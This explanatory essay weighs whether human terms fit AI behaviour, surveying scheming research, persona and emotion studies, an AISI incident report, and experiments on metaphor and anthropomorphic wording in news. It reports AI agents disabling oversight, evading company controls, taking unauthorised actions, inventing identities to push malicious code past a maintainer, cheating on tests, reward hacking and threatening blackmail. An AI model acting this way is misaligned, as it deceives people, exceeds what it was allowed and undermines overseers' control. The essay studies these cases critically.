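The critics' best reply is that a successful prediction proves little if a more mundane explanation would have predicted the same thing. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, make this argument against research on AI "scheming" in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers didn't intend. The paper compares the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.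 A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many scientists thought that apes had learned to make sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar cueing in AI experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal at all costs, told it that its developers wanted something else, and reported that it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. The description "it followed a very emphatic instruction" predicts this about as well as "it schemed". The objection is strong against words like "scheme" and "deceive", which attribute a lot to the model, but weaker against "trying to get". Even Terrace's more mundane explanation of Nim,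 that he signed until he got food, attributes a goal to him.

### The model as an actor

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London and DeepMind, and two co-authors propose a middle way in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). They accept that people will use words like "knows" and "thinks" about chatbots, because the precise substitutes are clumsy, but suggest applying the words to a character that the model plays. The instructions at the start of a conversation describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. On this account, a chatbot that threatens its user has no true self to reveal. Its training text contains many stories about rogue AI systems, so with the right prompting it will write what a rogue AI would say.

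Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser more than to an actor who has studied a part, and they illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot never settles on an object but gives answers that are consistent with one another, and when the user gives up, it names something that fits them all, such as a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. It would therefore be false to say that the chatbot "was thinking of a teapot", though a player who assumed this could still have made sense of every answer.

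*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also recommends role-play to keep fluent speech separate from any claim about experience. But Shanahan and colleagues themselves point out a limit that matters for security. When a model can send email or use other tools, they write, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". Hugging Face would have had to deal with the same intrusion whether the model was playing such an agent or was one.

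Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has developed the idea furthest. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to a language model, but that it is sensible to attribute them to "the Assistant", the character whose lines the model writes. The paper uses this to explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code in reply to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people. When the researchers changed the requests to ask openly for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same. On the paper's account, training strengthens whichever character fits the behavior, and someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions. The paper compares this to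 the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

Human-like reasoning is useful here because a description of the code alone would give no reason to expect a difference. However, Marks and colleagues mostly use it to explain results that other researchers had already published, which is an easier test than predicting new ones. They also say they are unsure how complete the account is. In one of their experiments, Claude had to continue the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a repugnant one. It gave an 88% probability to the side of the coin that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. The Assistant wasn't speaking at that point, so its preferences seem to have affected text outside its own turns.

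Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) defends describing AI models in human terms. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each. They then gave the model programming tests that it could not pass honestly. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. When the researchers strengthened the pattern artificially, the model cheated more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Anthropic says that none of this shows that the model feels anything, but that avoiding human terms altogether "comes with real costs", because developers may miss behaviour that matters.

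The link between the pattern and cheating would hold even if the researchers had called the pattern G0034, as Drew McDermott might have advised. But the name "desperate" also suggests where else to look for the pattern, such as in a long job where the model is about to run out of its allowance of text, and Anthropic found it there too. McDermott objected to names that don't help people make predictions, but this one does to some extent.

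*Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* (Fernando, 2026) gives the best answer to Anthropic. Randima Fernando, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, grants that the patterns can help researchers predict harmful actions. But he points out that a conversation about Paris will activate patterns related to food, and nobody concludes that the model is hungry. He worries about what happens when a company with a product to sell uses such language with the public. A company that could present its product as a conscious being would have a new defence against regulators and lawsuits. Anthropic's experiments don't address this worry, since they concern how useful the words are to researchers.

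### Playing down a danger

A second group of defenders thinks it is riskier to avoid human terms than to use them. The journalist Casey Newton made this case in July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. He had posted on Bluesky about reports that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to get round the company's controls, and the hostility of the replies surprised him. Some people called the attack a marketing stunt. One said the only intent came from the prompt that started the run, and that describing the rest in human terms was a category error. Another said the model wasn't sentient and had merely been trained on hacker stories. Newton thinks all these replies are excuses to stop thinking about AI and compares them to climate denial.

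Newton once saw value in avoiding human terms, because attributing intent to a model can excuse the people who built it. He now argues that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them, and that the attack showed both. He also thinks that a company whose servers are under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see these risks, though his column is unflattering to the industry.

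Newton is right that "the only intent came from the prompt" is a poor account of an attack that no prompt requested. But he chose critics who are easy to rebut. Eryk Salvaggio, who objects to "rogue", treats the same attack as a serious failure by OpenAI, and Summerfield and colleagues say they want stricter language because they take the risks seriously. Newton's most alarming statement, that OpenAI left its models unattended for days and they broke into another company, hardly needs a human term.

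Helen Toner is a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she calls it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected such an incident and still don't know how to prevent one. Her reason is reward hacking, in which an agent meets its goal in a way that nobody intended, sometimes by cheating. She freely describes the models in human terms, writing for example that they "concluded" that the best way to get a high score was to steal the answers, but she doesn't discuss this choice of words.

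Toner's remedies, however, all target companies. She wants developers to test their best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, not only before a release. For the longer term, she suggests incident-reporting rules and resident examiners like those regulators place inside large banks. Her article shows that a writer can discuss a machine's goals and still focus on its maker, although critics predict that such talk will draw attention away from the maker. One expert's article can't show how ordinary readers respond.

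Defenders of human terms can also cite an official source. In August 2026 newspapers and magazines reported that AISI had for the first time seen "risks around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. The remark comes from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

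AISI qualifies the remark with several caveats. No agent escaped from a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the task was solvable. The institute can't yet say when the agent treated its targets as real and when it treated them as part of a fictional test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) put "a heap of deception" in its headline, which is much stronger than AISI's "potentially deceptive behaviours".

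The word "deception" presupposes beliefs, so it matters that we are uncertain what the agent took to be real. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with the text in front of it, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a part. If the agent was processing the situation as fiction, it did not deceive in the full sense. Even then, "deception" would accurately describe what the maintainer faced. A report that mentioned only "unexpected text from several accounts" would leave out what other software projects most need to know, which is that the attack was a confidence trick on a human reviewer.

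Critics answer that a warning in human terms may draw attention to the wrong problem. In Ahmed's *‘Going rogue’* (2026), a column for Fortune, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that such language makes AI harder to control. Speaking of an incident with Anthropic's models, he adds that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That description would be too simple for the AISI case, because the institute never told an agent to deceive anyone, though it also never told one not to. Seth's warning about control is more convincing. People who think they face a rebel may neglect the internet connection, and AISI's own lessons were to restrict internet access, monitor runs as they happen and check that the tasks are solvable.

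### When a metaphor goes dead

The third defence is that readers no longer notice the metaphor. When a word first takes on a new use, readers have to work out how it resembles the old one. After enough repetition, they learn the new meaning directly. Computer security has many such words. A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but hides a harmful function, and many people understand the term without having read about Troy. A computer that "trusts" another accepts its messages without further checks, and administrators don't imagine that it feels confidence. Engineers use "confused deputy" for a precise fault, even though the term attributes a mental state. "Agent" has a similar history. Shanahan and colleagues note that computer scientists commonly apply it to any software that repeatedly takes in observations from its surroundings and acts on them.

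One sign that a metaphor is still alive is that writers extend it. "Sandbox" is dead by this test, since nobody writing about one mentions buckets and spades. "Escape" is evidently alive for Newton, who writes that a model able to "break out of its cage" will soon do more, and for Ahmed, who compares escaping models to prisoners. Another sign is that readers draw conclusions that only the old meaning supports. To test this, a researcher could tell one group that a chatbot "hallucinated" a court case and another that it "produced a false" one, then ask both whether the program had perceived something, or whether it would do better after a rest. If the groups answered alike, the word would be dead for those readers. Inie and colleagues found that human wording did not raise trust overall, which is compatible with such wording being dead, although trust is only one of the conclusions that readers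 might draw.

These signs suggest that "hallucinate" is a dead or dying metaphor among specialists. Marks and colleagues write, without quotation marks or explanation, that an OpenAI model sometimes "hallucinates" having run code on its own laptop. Ahmed, a senior editor at Fortune, still notices the word's original meaning and complains that models no longer malfunction but suffer "a far more human sounding affliction". His reaction is limited evidence, because anyone who writes a column about a word will start to notice its origin.

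The critics' best reply is that a metaphor engineers use as a plain technical term can still carry its original associations for people who read about their work. LaCroix and colleagues base their charge of "glosslighting" on this gap. A word can also keep an implication after people stop picturing the original image. Few readers of "went rogue" think of elephants, but the phrase still implies defiance. The defence that a term is merely conventional works well for "Trojan horse" and "trust", fairly well for "hallucinate", and poorly for "rogue".

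### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is not mainly about consciousness. Dennett set it aside, *Trilemma* makes no claim about it, and Anthropic says its results don't settle it. Some defenders go beyond claiming that human terms are useful. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if people can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the intentional stance is a human instinct wrongly triggered by language models, which have no beliefs. Both positions are compatible with accurate predictions, so Smolin and Wilder's results can't show which is right.

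A more practical disagreement is about how far to take the human comparison. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers generally treat the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a character that thinks it is mistreated might be written as resentful and sabotage its developer. Fernando regards concern for AI welfare as a step toward legal rights that would mainly protect the systems' makers and owners from liability, and he wants laws against AI personhood.

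Fernando accepts that human concepts help researchers steer a model, and Newton accepts that they can make a company seem less responsible. On security news, the two sides disagree most about how the audience will react. Newton expects people who hear that an agent pursued its own goal to take the danger more seriously and demand more of its maker, while Fernando and Ahmed expect them to demand less. None of the three has data on how readers react.

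## Whether a metaphor changes what readers want done

Psychologists have been testing for decades whether a metaphor changes what people think should be done about a problem, though mostly with subjects such as crime, elections and the economy. In the best-known experiments, published as *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same and gave the same figures, with crimes rising from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500.

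The students wrote down what Addison should do to reduce crime and underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and reform (better schools, jobs, looking for root causes). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who had read about crime as a beast and 56% from those who had read about it as a virus. Most students underlined the crime figures, and only 15 (3%) underlined the metaphor.

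In a second experiment, 253 American adults recruited online read either "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" or the same sentence with "virus" in place of "beast". Among those who read "beast", 71% chose enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The gap was almost as large as in the first experiment, and 7% of participants named the metaphor as an influence. The word had this effect only when it described crime. When people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, 64% and 65% chose enforcement, respectively.

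The metaphor's position also mattered. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked another group which of four areas they would investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the "beast" readers and 22% of the "virus" readers picked the police or the prisons, but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end. The researchers concluded that readers use an early metaphor to interpret what follows, such as a later remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened". If so, a word like "rogue" is most likely to influence readers when it appears in a headline.

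In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) repeated the test with a list of four or five policies, because people usually choose between policies that others have proposed. Across three experiments with 939 people, 42% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, against 31% of those who read "virus". About half of the people later asked to recall the word couldn't, but it had affected them as much as those who could. So if readers say that "went rogue" didn't influence them, that is weak evidence that it didn't.

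But how the researchers asked the question seems to have mattered more than the metaphor. The share choosing enforcement was 19% in one experiment, 76% in another and 39% in the third. The last two offered the same five policies and differed mainly in how people ranked them on the screen.

### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) pointed out in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* that the earlier experiments had compared the two metaphors only with each other. A difference between responses to "beast" and "virus" doesn't show how either compares with plain language, or whether anybody changed their mind. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked people to rank the policies both before and after reading. They also tried texts without the other figurative phrases, such as the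 weakened "defense systems", in case those were contributing to the effect.

Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their two favourite policies involved enforcement rather than reform. The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". After people read the report, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in a Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in an American one, whichever word the report used. The question beforehand was about large cities in general and the later one was about a city with a crime wave, so the news itself probably made people want more enforcement.

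Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the scoring. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement because 35 people in 2011 had rated them 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, a new group of 242 people rated them 37 on average. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted the programmes as reform and reanalysed the relevant answers from 876 people across the largest Amsterdam experiment and a new experiment of their own. Enforcement was now the first choice of 34% of the "beast" readers and 30% of the "virus" readers, whereas under the old scoring more of the "virus" readers had chosen it.

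The effect is fragile because it changes direction when researchers reclassify one of the five answers. Most of the effect came from neighbourhood watches, which 32% of "virus" readers chose, against 20% of "beast" readers. "Beast" readers were also somewhat more likely to choose welfare and jobs programmes, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The better evidence in the reply is a new experiment in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. Among "beast" readers, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of "virus" readers. If the words made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in 25.

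The Amsterdam results are also weaker evidence against an effect of metaphor than they seem. The largest experiment had about 350 readers for each word, and an experiment of that size would miss a real gap of 8 percentage points roughly half the time.

The effect is probably real but much smaller than the first reports suggested. The gap between the two words was 18 points in the first experiment and 11 in 2013, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky put it at 5 to 7 points in 2015. In 2011 they had written that the metaphor divided people more than party politics did, but in the later data party mattered more, with Republicans 10 to 20 points more likely than others to choose enforcement.

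### The lack of a neutral version

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also rejected the idea that "Crime is a problem" is neutral. They asked 248 people to rate, out of 100, how severe different phrases made crime seem. "Problem" scored 58, while "beast" and "virus" scored about 80. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors at 81, but people found it a far more ordinary expression. Deleting the noun doesn't produce a neutral text either, because "Crime is ravaging the city" has its own tone. An experiment can therefore show that two wordings lead to different answers, but not which one changed what readers would otherwise have thought.

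They also had doubts about asking people for their opinion beforehand. People who have just given an opinion may stick to it to be consistent, or change it because they think being asked again means a new answer is expected. Random assignment makes the earlier question unnecessary if the aim is only to compare two wordings.

This argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain the Amsterdam results. "Problem" sounds much milder than "beast", yet people who read "problem" wanted just as much enforcement.

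The same difficulty applies to AI. Suppose an experiment found that readers of "the agent went rogue" wanted stricter rules than readers of "the agent exceeded its permissions". A critic of the metaphor could say that "rogue" had alarmed people, while a defender could say that the bureaucratic phrase had lulled them. The experiment wouldn't show who was right. They would need a separate standard, such as whether readers correctly understood who did what and how. Editors have an easier task because they choose between actual phrases and can compare those directly.

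### What the averages amount to

Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002), averaged the results of many experiments comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones. It found an average correlation, r, of .07 between reading a metaphor and being persuaded. Van Stee's 2018 update put it at .09. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in people's answers associated with the metaphor, which is less than 1% in both cases. Sopory and Dillard estimated that r could reach .42 when a single new metaphor appears early in a message about a familiar subject.

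Later meta-analyses mostly use a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Burgers had also worked on the Amsterdam experiments. They included only studies that compared a metaphor with a non-metaphorical version, which excluded the original beast and virus experiments. The overall d was 0.11, but it depended heavily on what the researchers had varied. The average was 0.04 in the 55 studies that changed the words, for instance by writing that countries in the euro crisis were "under fire". It was 0.22 in the other 36, which used what Brugman and colleagues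 call metaphorical concepts. For example, a report that concentrates on who is ahead in the polls treats an election as a race even if the reporter never writes "neck and neck".

The larger figure isn't purely an effect of metaphor. A story about who is ahead contains different information from one about the candidates' policies, and readers may be responding to that information. Both figures may also be slightly too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished.

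Metaphorical words affected readers' beliefs more than their attitudes. The effect was 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy, and 0.27 on beliefs, including who was to blame and how serious a threat was. The figure for beliefs comes from only 16 studies, and its margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.48.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) covers political framing in general, with or without metaphor. Across 138 experiments, frames had an average effect of 0.41 on attitudes. This fell to 0.18 when people also saw a competing frame, as they often do outside the laboratory. The effect on behaviour was 0.11.

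To make these effects easier to compare, the last column below shows how many people out of 100 would support a measure after an average effect of each size, assuming that 50 would support it after reading the comparison text and that opinions follow a bell curve.

| Meta-analysis | Effect measured | Size | Supporters per 100, up from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sopory and Dillard | Metaphorical messages | r = .07 | 56 |
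| Sopory and Dillard | The same, under ideal conditions | r = .42 | 82 |
| Van Stee | Metaphorical messages | r = .09 | 57 |
| Brugman and colleagues | Metaphorical words, all outcomes | d = 0.04 | 52 |
| Brugman and colleagues | Metaphorical words, attitudes only | d = 0.03 | 51 |
| Brugman and colleagues | Metaphorical words, beliefs only | d = 0.27 | 61 |
| Brugman and colleagues | Metaphorical concepts, all outcomes | d = 0.22 | 59 |
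| Amsalem and Zoizner | Political frames, attitudes | d = 0.41 | 66 |
| Amsalem and Zoizner | The same, with a competing frame | d = 0.18 | 57 |
| Amsalem and Zoizner | Political frames, behaviour | d = 0.11 | 54 |

For beliefs and behaviour, "supporters" means people who hold the belief or act as the frame suggests. This rough conversion gives a sense of scale. A change from 50 to 52 could decide a close referendum, but people wouldn't notice it among their friends.

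### A familiar word in a news story

"Went rogue" meets only some of Sopory and Dillard's ideal conditions. It often comes early, in the headline, but it isn't new, and few readers know much about AI agents. The closest match in the table, the figure for metaphorical words and attitudes, suggests the phrase would change support for a policy by about one reader in 100. The later beast and virus experiments would suggest a few more, but they compared two vivid metaphors that pointed to opposite remedies. "Rogue" doesn't point to an obvious remedy. Some readers might want stricter rules for the company and others a ban on the machine. If the word pushed readers in different directions, the average change could be near zero even though individuals had changed their minds.

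A news story also gives readers facts and other frames, which should weaken the effect of any one word. In the Amsterdam experiments, people's preferences changed in response to the report of rising crime but not to the metaphor. Scientific American's headline about the OpenAI agent used both "went rogue" and a rival frame, "admits".

The figures for beliefs give critics of human terms more support. If they carry over to AI, a word like "rogue" could noticeably change whom readers blame and how threatening they think the agent is, but barely change which law they want. The critics' fears about how readers picture the attack and assign responsibility would then be better founded than their fear about regulation.

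Metaphors could have larger effects for AI than for crime, though experiments on crime can't settle this. People already have opinions about crime, and Republicans, who tended to favour enforcement anyway, hardly responded to the metaphor. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2015), a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, similarly found that frames strengthened voters' existing party loyalties, whichever side the frames favoured. Fewer people have settled views on what an AI agent should be allowed to do. Steen and colleagues also suggest that readers may rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject, as many would with an AI agent. However, Sopory and Dillard found metaphors more persuasive when the subject was familiar, which suggests the effects could be smaller for AI.

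The effect of repeated exposure is also unknown. Brugman and colleagues counted only people's first exposure to a frame, but someone who follows the news may read about rogue agents every week for months. The effects could build up, or readers could stop noticing the metaphor.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 readers for each version of a story to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.04. That is about ten times the total number of participants in Inie and colleagues' test of human wording and trust. A smaller experiment that finds no effect of the word "rogue" can rule out a large effect, but not one this small.

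An editor could delete the word "rogue" from a story and still keep the metaphor by organizing the story as an escape and a pursuit, with the company's decisions in the last paragraph. Evidence from political news suggests that this organization would affect readers more than the word did.

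## How common human terms are in AI news, and whether they change readers' views

Whether human terms have a cumulative effect on readers depends partly on how often readers see them. Researchers have counted these terms in AI news in several ways, with results ranging from under 3% of sentences to 88% of articles.

### Counting human terms

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, found a way to measure human wording without a list of suspect words. Their program takes a sentence about a piece of technology, hides the name of the technology and has a small language model guess what belongs in the gap. In "The system refused to answer", the words "he" or "she" could easily replace "the system". In "Engineers installed the system overnight", "it" is a much better fit. The score for a sentence is

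A = log(P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the total probability that the model gives to pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human is the total for pronouns such as "it". A score of 0 means that the two are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. In one random sample of sentences the average was −3.28, so in a typical sentence the non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely.

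Cheng and colleagues scored about 602,000 computer science and statistics abstracts from 2007 to 2023 for human-like language, along with the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited those papers. The news text scored higher than the abstracts in each of the ten largest research fields. Scores for the abstracts rose over the period, but scores for the news text did not rise significantly. This counts against the idea that journalists began describing AI in human terms during the chatbot boom, although the data end in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

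The score depends on a sentence's grammar, not its claims, so a high score doesn't prove that a headline is misleading. For example, a news sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" scored high, while a sentence about DeepMind's efforts to make models that mimic human cognition scored low. The comparison also covers only articles that cite a research paper, and a report on a hacked company may have no reason to cite one.

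*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined more ordinary news, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles came from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. A program labelled the role of each phrase in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and a sentence counted as human-like if it gave AI a role that normally belongs to a person, such as thinker or speaker. The number of human-like sentences rose from 190 before the launch to 1,011 afterwards, but their share of each period's sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%.

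Human wording thus made up a smaller share of AI coverage, but the total amount grew about fivefold because the sites went from publishing 132 articles about AI a month to 842. An ordinary newspaper reader would have seen it far more often, although someone who read only AI news would have seen it slightly less. The share may have fallen partly because one type of story went out of fashion. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences came from stories in which an image generator showed what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age.

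Two of the researchers classified samples of these sentences by hand and agreed on only about 60% of them. The one trained in computer science tended to see no human comparison, or just an established technical term, where the one trained in social science saw human qualities. So a phrase that engineers read as a technical term may well suggest human qualities to other readers.

Other counts are further apart. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found some human-like description of AI in 88% of news articles and 74% of research abstracts from the same year. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University reached nearly the opposite conclusion after they and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" or "ChatGPT" next to verbs such as "knows", "needs" and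 "understands". *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reported that these pairings were much less frequent than the researchers had assumed. Many of the pairings they found were not human-like in context. "AI needs electricity", for example, no more implies desire than "the car needs petrol" does. Mackiewicz concludes that strict lists of forbidden words are a mistake.

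Some of the disagreement comes from counting sentences in one case and articles in the other. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected had about eight sentences each that mentioned AI. If each of those sentences had a 2.33% chance of describing AI in human-like terms, about 18% of articles would contain at least one such description. That is still far below 88%, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from the definitions. Ryazanov and colleagues left out pronouns and human names, for instance, while Shardlow and colleagues counted any form of human-like description. Draisey gives no frequencies for the mental verbs, but they are a narrow category too.

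The counts provide little information about security news in particular. "Went rogue" and "escaped" describe neither thought nor speech, so a search for mental verbs would miss them, and Ryazanov and colleagues' method probably would too. Both studies with a detailed timeline also end in 2023, three years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

### Two versions of the same articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test of whether human wording changes readers' views. The researchers collected 900 responses from Americans with no background in computer science. Each participant read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, and took a nine-question reading test. The researchers excluded people who got fewer than seven answers right, which left 815.

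Four of the five groups read neutral explanatory articles. Two read about language models and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, the researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version used verbs associated with people and presented the AI as acting by itself. The other used plainer verbs and presented the AI as something people use.

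The wording in the human version was "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", which became "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. For recommendation systems, the plain version also mentioned companies in some sentences where the human version left them out. "Smart engines" that make predictions became algorithms that "companies use to make predictions", the kind of change Bender and Inie recommend.

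Participants answered questions on five subjects before and after reading. To measure blame, the researchers described cases such as a restaurant chatbot that gave wrong information about allergies, after which a customer nearly died. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible. They also gave their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well testing could make it safe, and whether it was good for society. The researchers turned the answers into 13 outcomes and calculated the effect of the wording on each one:

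effect = (change after human wording) − (change after plain wording)

The changes need to be compared across groups because the questions before and after were often different. On loss of control, for example, the earlier statements were mild, such as that people may come to rely on AI too much, while the later ones included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. As one would expect, agreement fell in every group. Averaged over the two technologies, it fell by 0.52 points on a five-point scale after the human wording and by 0.55 after the plain wording, so the estimated effect of the wording was 0.03 points.

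A conventional significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't measure how strongly the data support there being none. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio saying how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another:

BF01 = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A BF01 of 6 means the data are six times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has one. BF10 is the inverse of BF01, so it measures the evidence for an effect. Hou and colleagues followed the usual convention of treating values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, values above 3 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong evidence.

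With the two technologies combined, there was evidence for 12 of the 13 outcomes that human wording had no effect. The result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The table shows the results most relevant to the critics' fears, and those for the fifth group, which read articles warning about AI. In the last column, a figure below 1/3 is evidence that opinions did not change.

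| Outcome | Human or plain wording: evidence for no effect (BF01) | Warning articles: evidence for a change (BF10) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 0.21 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 0.31 |
| Responsibility of the AI | 7.32 | 0.45 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 0.68 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 7.96 | 36.87 |
| AI's impact on society | 8.21 | 147,324 |

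The Bayes factors for wording depend on how large the researchers assumed the effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues assumed an effect on the order of one-eighth of the scale, which is half a point on the question about losing control. The experiments on crime and politics suggest that a few words usually have a much smaller effect.

Hou and colleagues also repeated the analysis for each technology separately, assuming an effect half as large. The number of results favouring no effect fell from 17 out of 26 to 5 out of 26, and the rest were inconclusive. They describe the results as generally consistent, and none favoured an effect. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

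The study had about 360 readers for each wording, which gave it roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the 0.27 that Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words on beliefs, including beliefs about blame, but it had almost no chance of detecting the 0.03 they found for attitudes.

The evidence for no effect is also weaker for language models, the technology behind the incidents in security news. For the language-model articles alone, the results favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 outcomes. The results for the AI's responsibility and for loss of control were inconclusive, though they leaned towards no effect.

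### Warnings that did change opinions

The experiment included the warning articles to test whether people change their minds about AI in a single sitting. The 97 people in that group read a white paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the fears of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards, they rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale and had less confidence in safety testing.

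Readers' views on responsibility changed much less. Even a story about a chatbot blackmailing somebody did not noticeably change whom they blamed in other cases. The results favoured no change in how much responsibility they assigned to the user and the developer, and were inconclusive for the AI.

Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. They found no clear change in agreement on loss of control after the warnings (a fall of 0.14 points), but agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the four groups that read neutral articles. Since all five groups answered the same questions, the warnings may well have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

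Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is a reasonable reading, but the warnings don't cleanly separate the two, because the researchers kept the articles' original wording and a chatbot threatening an executive is difficult to describe without human terms. A plain-language version of the same warnings would have shown whether the facts alone were enough. The researchers chose risk-focused articles partly because Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) had found that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI.

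News coverage has moved toward these warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues found language related to danger in 37.7% of AI articles before ChatGPT's launch and 44.8% afterwards. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sampled sentences with such language from before the launch, and in about two-thirds of those from after it. If substance matters more than style, this shift probably affected readers more than any change in the verbs.

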